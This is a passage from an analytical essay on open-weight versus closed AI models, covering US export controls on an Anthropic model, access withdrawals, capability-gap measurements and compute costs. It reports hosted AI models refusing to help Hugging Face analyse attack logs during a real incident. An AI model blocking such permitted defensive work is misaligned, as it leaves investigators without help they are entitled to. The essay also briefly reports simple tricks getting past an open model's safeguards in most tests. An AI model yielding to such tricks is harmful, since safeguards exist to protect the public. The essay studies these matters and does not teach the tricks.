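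Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same code. The tested models included Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, whose models are generally open-weight. If Anthropic is right, the order cut customers off from one model while the ability that had caused alarm remained available in others. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

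On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that losing access had weakened the cyber defences of American allies. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to important new models, help with testing them and prompt warnings of misuse. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria for doing so.

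The Commerce Department had often sent chip firms private letters requiring a licence for particular exports to China, but an order covering every foreign person in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying code or technology, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

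Few people outside the department had a say in the decision. Its export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Members of Congress who wrote a letter six days after the order were still relying on public accounts and outside experts to work out its legal basis (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

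One official ended everyone's access to a leading model in an evening, which is what defenders of open weights fear. The order worked because Anthropic was able to obey it, as Schelling's reasoning about people who can't give way would predict. Willison thought the signatories of the open-weights letter were reasonable to fear limits on open models after what happened to Fable 5.

The case also has limits as evidence. Customers had had Fable 5 for only three days, so few can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. Because the loss was temporary, in Commey's terms it reduces the everyday benefits of controlled access but isn't one of the lasting losses that would count most heavily against control. Even if there had been nothing to worry about in this case, the critics' point would still stand, because a flaw that did open the way to devastating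 attacks would call for the power to withdraw access. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Open release wouldn't have put Anthropic beyond the government's reach either, because officials could have pressed it not to publish the weights. That same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers at the government's request.

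### Refusing customers because of who owns them

A provider can also withdraw access without being ordered to. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that were more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other countries where it doesn't sell its products. The rule applied wherever the customer operated, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore lost access too. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the country's intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve rival models. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

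This is a mild form of confiscation, since the customers lost a service they had paid for but did not own. It also shows why a provider's past conduct is a poor guide for customers. The Singapore subsidiary may have broken no rule, and it could not change where its parent was based.

Developers of open-weight models can also exclude particular users, but they have to rely on those users to comply. Meta withheld the right to use the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 from individuals and companies based in the European Union. A French company with a good legal department would have avoided these models, but a hobbyist there could still download them from a mirror.

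### How Hugging Face analysed its attack logs

After the July 2026 attack on its systems, Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, hosted models including Claude Opus and Fable refused to help. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers.

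Hugging Face's staff turned instead to GLM 5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run locally before they need one, but adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

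Anthropic had tightened Fable's safeguards two weeks earlier to get the export controls lifted. Nobody has shown that the new filter caused these refusals, and Opus blocked the requests as well. But the two events illustrate a drawback of central control, because a provider under pressure to stop attackers will tend to stop some defenders too.

The case is good evidence that open weights can be useful in an emergency, but weaker evidence that their permanence matters. Hugging Face benefited from holding a capable model with no outside filter, and it would have benefited just as much if Z.ai could have recalled the model but hadn't. Few victims are as well prepared as Hugging Face, which has its own accelerators and staff who work with open models every day. A reader who commented on its report asked whether a small organisation could do the same, and another answered that four of Nvidia's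 desktop Spark computers would be enough. Even with the right computers, a hospital that had never run its own model would struggle to set one up during an attack.

The providers could also fix much of this by giving verified investigators access with fewer restrictions. Access to Mythos 5 already works roughly this way. But investigators would still depend on the provider's approval, and in June even approved Mythos users lost access for two weeks.

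### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the company that so badly needed an open model, is also where most people go to find one. On September 3, Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion. According to Huang, more than 18 million people use the site to share more than 3 million models, and more than 200,000 companies find, test or deploy models through it.

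Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer, that users could choose their own software, cloud and chips, and that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to build or deploy through the site. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the first promise, because more models mean more demand for its chips.

The promise about chips deserves the closest attention. Without breaking it as Huang worded it, Nvidia could support rival chips and still make its own work a little better, by testing new models on Nvidia chips first or making them the default. Nvidia also hasn't bound itself to an outside party, unlike Schelling's buyer, who did so with his bet. Redis promised in 2018 to keep its open licence permanently, and abandoned the promise six years later.

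The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report cited on October 28 in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The department was already investigating how Nvidia sells its chips, including whether it had pressured buyers. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, so Gladstein was premature when he wrote in November as if Nvidia already owned Hugging Face.

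Even a hostile owner of Hugging Face could not delete the copies on other people's disks. Users could turn to torrents, developers' own websites or rival sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Runway's deletion of Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggests that they would recover quickly from the loss of one model. But the mirrors of that model appeared on Hugging Face, where people already knew to look and where their software could fetch the file after a small change. If the site dropped a whole class of models, perhaps at a government's request, users would also need a new place to find copies and a way to check that nobody had tampered with them.

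### Surviving copies and lawful use

No developer or government in these cases managed to eliminate a popular model once its weights had spread. This strongly supports the first step of the argument for permanence, which is that copies last.

The cases provide much less evidence about whether companies and public bodies could keep using a banned model openly and at scale. WizardLM-2 is the closest example, since a commercial service kept selling access to it after Microsoft's researchers took it down. But its licence allowed this, no government objected, and the researchers seem to have made no effort to stop it. LLaMA is evidence against continued open use, because businesses could not lawfully build on the leaked copies and other groups began making a replacement.

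Nobody has yet seen what happens when a rich country orders its cloud providers to drop a leading open-weight model and punishes companies that keep using it. The number of businesses still using the model a year later, whose machines they used, and what they paid would be a better measure of the effect than the number of mirrors, since a file can sit on 10,000 disks without anyone running it. For a model as large as Kimi K3, continued use would depend on how many businesses could run it without a cloud company's help.

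## Who keeps releasing open models and how far they trail

Surviving copies of a model don't improve, and no past release obliges anyone to publish a better one. The best evidence about future open releases is what companies have published since 2024 and what they have held back.

### Meta's two changes of course

Meta's record is a good test of how far to trust a company's promises about open release, because the company has changed course twice. In the essay he published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Zuckerberg gave a business reason to believe him, which was that Meta didn't depend on selling access to its models, so giving Llama away didn't undercut its revenue as it would a closed provider's. But he also said on a podcast that year that open release might become unsafe if AI's abilities changed significantly. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in July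 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

Meta released its next leading model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 but did not release the weights. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026) reports that the company cited safety. Meta reversed itself again on August 10, when it published Muse Glimmer, a family of small models for laptops and desktop computers. It also pledged to publish Muse Spark 1.2, which *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) describes as the company's most advanced model on the market.

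Meta kept that pledge. It had promised the weights in the coming weeks and released them nine weeks later, on October 15, with *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) makes clear that Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2 under a new name.

Meta's licence is less generous than the announcement suggests. The company says many developers can use the model for free under "limited commercial terms", which implies that some can't. According to eWeek, Meta has also promised its independent directors authority over the safety criteria for future releases. That makes the next release depend less on Zuckerberg, but the directors could also use their authority to block it.

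The business reason he gave in 2024 has also weakened. Meta now offers Muse models to developers through its own API, so free weights compete with a Meta product. Nolan suggests other motives: openness sets Meta apart after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and it gives Meta an argument for government support. Meta would have less need to set itself apart this way if its models caught up.

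Neither reversal affected the copies of Llama 3.1 that people already had, but those copies became outdated. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Meta published the largest version only 71 days after a closed model reached the same score. Someone still running it when Muse Glimmer came out was about 27 months behind.

### The companies that publish now

Moonshot currently publishes the strongest open-weight model. It launched Kimi K3 on its own service in mid-July 2026 and released the weights 11 days later. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed the same pattern. The model was in use by October 23, and Moonshot released the weights on Hugging Face on November 4, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi site calls K3.1 Pro the company's most capable open-weight model. Launching a hosted version first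 lets Moonshot earn money before other hosts can undercut it. It also leaves a week or two in which the company or a government could stop the release of the weights.

The licence information below comes from the developers and from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The motives are partly inference.

| Supplier | Licence | Stated or likely motive |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Restricted for Kimi K2 Thinking (2025), unrestricted for K2.6 (2026) | Reaching customers who wouldn't use a Chinese service |
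| Z.ai | Unrestricted for GLM-5 | The same |
| DeepSeek | MIT for R1, unrestricted for V3.2 | The same |
| Meta | Its own licence, with commercial limits | Standing out from closed rivals and winning political support |
| OpenAI | Unrestricted for gpt-oss | Serving users who need local models without giving away its best one |

Publishing weights gets a Chinese developer into markets where people distrust its servers, as happened with R1 in countries that restricted DeepSeek's app. It also lets a developer short of chips reach more users than it could serve itself, because other people supply the machines.

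Nvidia also publishes open models, called Nemotron. Amazon joined the suppliers on December 1, 2026, with Ergo. Raschka ranks Ergo first among American open-weight models, a position Meta had held for less than seven weeks.

Almost all of these companies withhold what others would need to replace them as suppliers. In August 2026 Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything, including the data and code. But none of the leading open-weight models comes from such a programme.

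### Which motives would survive success

A company that is behind can attract attention by publishing its weights. Publication also hurts the leaders more than it hurts the company, which has few paying customers to lose. Both reasons to publish weaken if the company takes the lead. So far no company that releases open models has had to decide whether to continue once it was ahead. In the ranking Mozilla reproduced for September 1, the four highest-scoring models were closed and the next four were open.

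OpenAI's releases suggest that a company at the frontier is willing to publish models if they are well behind its best. It published gpt-oss on August 5, 2025, and released GPT-5 two days later as a hosted model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests, the larger gpt-oss model scores 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. Releases like gpt-oss protect people who need privacy or a local copy, but do little to restrain the prices of the newest closed models.

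Sellers of chips and cloud computing, such as Nvidia and Amazon, have a more durable motive, because a better free model can bring them more business. But that doesn't guarantee they will publish their best work. Alibaba has a large cloud business and has published many Qwen models, yet Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through an API. It scored 149, while the strongest version of Qwen3 with published weights scored 146.

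The Chinese developers' motive for releasing open models could also persist if they take the lead, because a better model wouldn't make foreign government ministries trust servers in China. But a leading model would be worth more to its maker, which might then sell it only to customers who trust the company. The Chinese government would also have a stronger reason to keep the model in the country.

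### What could cut the supply

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through a website or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

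The exemption protects models that people already have, but officials could still refuse a licence for the next one, however simple the form. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the draft came out. Beijing may not want to stop such releases, but it is creating the means to do so.

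A crackdown on distillation could slow the supply of open models without forbidding any release. American officials accuse Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. eWeek reports that Zuckerberg wants American policy to make distillation easier, on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from its own Muse Spark. A crackdown would therefore hurt developers who learn from rivals' models, but not those who already have a large model of their own.

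Commey's model can be used to estimate how much longer defenders would wait for a substitute for a withheld model if providers blocked distillation. In the model, the rate at which defenders find a substitute is the sum of the rates for each route, such as distillation or a foreign release. The baseline total is 0.70 a year, which gives an average wait of 1.43 years. If distillation provided 0.30 of that total, a figure chosen only for illustration, blocking it completely would leave 0.40 and raise the average wait to 2.5 years.

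The addition is valid only if the routes are independent. Commey assumes they are, but they may not be. If Chinese companies can publish strong models partly because they distil American ones, blocking distillation would also reduce foreign releases and make the wait even longer. A developer can also prevent distillation without any law on copying, by keeping its best model inside the company.

Suppliers may also keep publishing models but leave some abilities out. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). That addresses a fear among critics of open release, but a company with attack logs to analyse, as Hugging Face had in July, might need the skills that Moonshot tried to reduce.

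### How researchers measure the gap

Most measures of the gap count the time since the best closed model was only as good as today's best open-weight one. They use different tests and different standards for what is equally good.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest score and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results and treated the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of those recalculations. The gap grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's actual score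 to be higher. Its earlier study, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, had found a gap of three months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from attacks on a simulated corporate network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them.

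Mozilla worked from the length of tasks that models can complete, using data from the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which it succeeds half the time. For Opus 4.6 this was about 12 hours. The closed models' horizon was 1.74 times the open models', and it doubled every 5.5 months. The gap is therefore the time in which the closed models' horizon grows by a factor of 1.74:

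log₂(1.74) × 5.5 months ≈ 4.4 months.

Mozilla also found that the open models' horizon was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, the open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified, and a small change in either rate would change that estimate a lot.

The most recent estimate comes from Raschka, who used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On the day K3.1 Pro's weights came out, it equalled Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, because nobody had published a better open model in the intervening 29 days.

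| Source | Tests | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Index of many tests | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Index of many tests | December 3, 2026 | 3 months |

An open model's lag is smallest on the day it is released, so an average over many days, which includes the waits between releases, is higher. If each new open model is two months behind when it appears and the next one comes four months later, the lag climbs from two months to six, drops back to two, and averages four. So Epoch's four months and Raschka's 64 days may describe much the same situation.

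This also helps to reconcile two results about hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a gap at the top of AISI's range, even though Z.ai had meanwhile released the stronger GLM-5.3. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's hacking index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). But GLM-5.3 had been out since August at the latest, and the same comparison on August 21 would have given a gap of four to five and a half months.

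### What changed in November

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. On the index Raschka used, it scored 368 on December 3, compared with 337 for K3.1 Pro and 323 for Amazon's Ergo. The release widened K3.1 Pro's gap in points but didn't change its lag in days, because K3.1 Pro still matched the same closed model from September.

In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. That gap matters to anyone who wants an alternative to the newest closed model.

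None of the other measurements includes the November releases. Mozilla put the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index at five points on September 1. The highest closed score on that index was 169 in October, according to Mantell and Stewart. Epoch's November 11 newsletter gives Fable 5.2 a score of 174, so open models had to gain five points in a few weeks to keep the gap from growing. Mozilla's estimate from task lengths used Opus 4.6, from February, as the closed model, and several stronger closed models have appeared since.

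At hacking, GLM-5.3 falls between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which would put open models seven to nine months behind by early December unless a newer one has overtaken it. K3.1 Pro is the obvious candidate, but Moonshot tried to make it worse at hacking.

### Where the averages mislead

How far open models trail depends heavily on the task. When K3 appeared, it came first on a test in which developers judge website code without knowing which model wrote it, according to Mozilla. It nearly matched OpenAI's Sol on tasks done by typing commands to a computer (88.3 to 88.8), but was clearly behind Fable 5 on professional knowledge work. Mozilla notes that the models' developers ran most of these tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

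Open models also trail closed ones by more on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 sets of tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI has seen the same pattern and thinks developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public tests. This is consistent with a trial in which Epoch's staff gave six leading models 11 tasks from their own jobs. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined work such as coding, while the open-weight models struggled even with that.

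In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against using one fixed set of tests to compare models across several years, since each test reflects the period when it was written. Once most models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer separate them, and the gap seems to vanish. On a very hard new test, earlier models all score near zero, and their order is mostly chance. Cloutier and colleagues still think something real has changed. They say nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's fortune.

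### Models that nobody outside has tested

All these comparisons measure the gap from the date a closed model becomes available for testing, but its developer had it earlier. If Anthropic had used Fable 5.1 internally for three months before release (an invented figure), K3.1 Pro would have been about six months behind what Anthropic's staff could use on December 3, rather than three. Epoch AI and Raschka both warn that unreleased models may make the real gap larger.

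Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic employees, reported that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks on its own. Restricting access to Mythos Preview therefore gave a head start of less than half a year, at least in hacking. The paper also found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, which is the kind of weakness that critics of open release complain about.

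Open developers also have unreleased models, and Moonshot's staff must have used K3.1 Pro before anyone else did. But unreleased models don't protect people threatened by a monopolist, who can only fall back on weights they can download. For them, the relevant gap is between the best published weights and the monopolist's best model, including any it has kept secret.

### If releases stopped

As long as someone keeps releasing open models, the lag varies within a range of months. If everyone stopped, it would grow by a month every month. The table uses Mozilla's figures to give a rough estimate of the consequences, starting from a lag of 4.4 months and assuming that closed models' time horizon keeps doubling every 5.5 months.

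| Time since the last open release | Lag | Closed models' time horizon compared with open models' |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 months | 1.7 times as long |
| 6 months | 10.4 months | 3.7 times |
| 1 year | 16.4 months | 7.9 times |
| 2 years | 28.4 months | 36 times |

At the start, a company that lost its hosted model could switch to an open one and split its longest jobs in two. After two years without a new open release, it would be replacing a model that could do a month of work with one that could do less than a day's. People could narrow the gap by retraining the old open model or connecting it to better software, though closed developers could do the same with theirs.

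Open releases are unlikely to stop completely while so many companies publish for different reasons. A more likely danger is that one country's suppliers all stop together, for instance because Beijing refuses export licences. On December 3 the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind the closed frontier, 84 days further behind than K3.1 Pro. If American developers kept their pace, they would need about three months to match K3.1 Pro, and by then the best open model would trail the closed frontier by about six months. The lag would then fluctuate around that level. Open models would offer weaker protection against monopoly and lock-in, and that protection would depend on the continued willingness to publish of Amazon, Meta and a few other American companies, most of which also sell access to closed models or to the machines that run them.

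## How much computing power it takes to use and replace a released model

A company can rent enough accelerators to run one copy of a very large open model for about $64 an hour. Running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre, and training a better model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. So a permanent copy may guarantee that someone can keep using a model, but not that they can do as much with it as the owner of a data centre can, or replace it when it becomes outdated.

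### Running one copy

Kimi K3 is one of the largest models anyone can download. It has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot trained it to work with most of them at a precision of 4 bits each, so holders can run it at that size without compressing it further. Four bits are half a byte, which gives

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

Since 1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5, a holder would need 18 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each for the weights alone.

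The real file is somewhat larger, at 1,561 gigabytes, according to Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide by a company that rents out accelerators. It would fill 20 of these chips. Each block of 4-bit weights comes with an extra number that sets its scale. Moonshot also left several parts of K3, including the one that reads images, at higher precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*.

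K3 needs a lot of memory but fairly little calculation for its size. It contains 896 "experts", which are separate blocks of weights, and uses only 16 of them for each token (a word or part of a word). According to Kimi's model card, 104 billion weights are active for each token, less than 4% of the total. But the next token may require different experts, so the accelerators have to keep all of them in memory.

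Hyperstack ran K3 on four machines with a total of 32 Nvidia H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen chips would have had too little memory for both the model and users' conversations. The software also had to split the model into equal parts, so the number of chips had to divide both the 96 attention heads that work in parallel in each layer and the layer's width of 7,168 numbers. The next number after 16 that divides both is 32. Each machine took about half an hour to download the weights, and K3 was answering questions 11 minutes after the software started.

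Newer chips have more memory, so running a model takes fewer of them. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends eight Nvidia B300 or eight AMD MI355X chips. For efficiency, Moonshot's Kimi site recommends at least 64 accelerators.

| Hardware | Accelerators for one copy of K3 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 or AMD MI355X | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 16 |
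| Nvidia H100 | 32 |
| Moonshot's recommendation | 64 or more |

Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) puts the price of AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each. At an assumed $40,000 each, eight chips would cost $320,000, not including the rest of the machine or the electricity. Renting Hyperstack's 32 older chips for a year, at $64 an hour for the whole set, would cost about $560,000. Large hospitals, many universities and many medium-sized companies could afford either option.

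For light use, though, a private copy is expensive. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, so $64, the hourly cost of a private copy, buys about 4.3 million tokens. Hyperstack's machines could handle up to 49 requests at once. To match Moonshot's price, ignoring input charges, they would have to run all 49 continuously at about 24 tokens a second each. An office that asks a few hundred questions a day would do better to use a host and keep the weights on a hard drive in case the host cuts it off.

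That plan depends on finding machines when they are needed. Hyperstack's $64 price was for surplus capacity, which the company can take back when it needs it.

Defenders of open release can still point out how much one copy can do. Kimi describes K3 reproducing an astrophysics result in about two hours, when an experienced researcher would typically need one or two weeks. Two hours on Hyperstack's machines would cost $128. Those machines would probably be slower than Moonshot's, because H100s have to convert 4-bit weights before calculating with them, but even if the job took five times as long, it would cost only $640. Moonshot presumably chose a flattering example, but if K3 can do even a fraction of such work reliably, a small organisation with the weights has gained a great deal, whatever the owners of data centres can do.

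### Models that fit on one graphics card

To avoid depending on rented machines, people need a model small enough to run on hardware they keep at home or in the office. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory. It can hold at most 64 billion weights at 4 bits each, and K3 has more than 40 times that many. The practical limit is lower because the card also has to hold the conversation in memory.

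Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models for such a card, which then cost less than $2,500, matched the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag in everyday use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. Two months later, Epoch AI found that open-weight models of any size trailed the best models by about three months on average. If the two estimates are comparable, people who wanted a model that no data centre operator could cut off had to accept one a further three to nine months behind.

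Mozilla found that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, the best closed model can handle tasks about twice as long as a model 6 months behind it can, and about four and a half times as long as a model 12 months behind.

The dissident Gladstein describes can manage with a year-old model, but the copies that are hardest to take away are also the least useful against a monopolist.

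### Running thousands of copies

At Moonshot's recommended 64 accelerators per copy, an owner of 100,000 accelerators could run about 1,560 copies of K3, and an owner of 64 could run one. If better chips cut the requirement to eight per copy, they could run 12,500 and eight copies respectively, so the larger owner would still run about 1,560 times as many.

Each copy can also handle several requests at once, and the number depends on how much memory is left over. Hyperstack's machines had room for about 140,000 tokens of conversation. Shared among 49 requests, that is fewer than 2,900 tokens each, enough for short questions. A long job, in which the model reads documents, writes programs and keeps track of what it has tried, might need 50,000 tokens, so only two would fit at once.

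The table applies these figures to three holders of the same weights. For the largest holder, it uses OpenAI's computing capacity, which Epoch AI estimates to be the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, based on the electric power OpenAI has disclosed.

| Holder | H100s | Copies of K3 | Short questions at once | Long jobs at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer renting Hyperstack's set-up | 32 | 1 | 49 | 2 |
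| Owner of 100,000 accelerators | 100,000 | 3,125 | about 153,000 | 6,250 |
| OpenAI, if it ran nothing else | 1.7 million | about 53,000 | about 2.6 million | about 106,000 |

The last row is a very rough estimate, because OpenAI needs many of its chips for training and has a mix of chips whose memory may not match their speed. It still gives an idea of how unequal two holders of the same weights can be.

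This inequality hardly matters to someone who wants a contract explained, since they can read only one answer at a time. It matters more when models do research or office work with little supervision. Kimi reports that K3 designed a small chip during a 48-hour run, and that it analysed 391 gravitational-wave events by splitting the work among more than 20 copies of itself. A company that can run 6,250 such jobs at once can test thousands of ideas in the time a competitor limited to two jobs takes to test two.

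More computing can also produce better answers from the same weights. K3 has three settings for how long it reasons before it replies, and an owner can have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. Suppose that each attempt takes an hour and has a 1% chance of success, and that checking an answer is easy, as it is when a program either passes its tests or doesn't. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

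1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 2% for two attempts, 63% for 100 and more than 99% for 500. An owner who can run 6,250 long jobs has an almost certain solution within an hour. Someone who can run two at a time needs a little over ten days to make 500 attempts.

In this example the small owner succeeds after ten days. That delay may not matter to a newspaper going through leaked documents, but it could be far too long for a company whose network is under attack. The formula also assumes that every attempt has an independent chance of success. If the model lacks an idea that the problem requires, all 500 attempts will usually fail. For work that is hard to check, such as a business strategy, the owner may not be able to tell which attempt was best.

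Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which increased 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year before. But Mantell and Stewart reported in June 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. If that continues, small users of open models will have to bid for machines against the companies that already have the most.

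### What it costs to train a successor

Hyperstack's price works out at $2 an hour for each H100. At that rate, 100,000 of them for 90 days would cost

100,000 × 90 × 24 × $2 = $432 million.

This estimate is only illustrative, since nobody could rent 100,000 surplus chips at the surplus price, and it leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments. But it is consistent with the *International AI Safety Report*'s figure of hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. The same money would rent the machines needed to run one copy of K3 for about 770 years.

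Buying the machines costs far more than renting them for three months. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading systems in early 2025 had more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware and used as much power as a medium-sized city. The computing power used to train the most notable models had grown about fourfold each year since 2010. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, somebody who matched the largest site today and then stopped building would have less than a tenth of the largest site's capacity in two years.

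A group that only wants to keep an open model useful needs much less computing power. It can train K3 further on recent documents to update its knowledge, or on examples of a particular task. It could also find better methods. Kimi says changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning computing power into ability. But the owners of large data centres can use published methods too, and will usually get more out of them. Unless people can pool computers scattered around the world, anyone who wants to replace the best open models with better ones needs access to a very large data centre.

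### Who owns the accelerators

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, largely because it designs its own chips. The estimate covers the main data-centre chips but excludes those smuggled into China.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have rented the vast majority of their computing power, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Both have shown interest in owning more. Defenders of open weights most often cast these two companies as future monopolists, yet both have relied on other companies for computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to open-weight models on the same clouds as closed ones.

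The distribution by country is even more lopsided. Epoch AI used customs records to track chips leaving Taiwan, where companies package almost all advanced AI chips. 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the United States had acquired 72% of AI computing power since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips were weaker.

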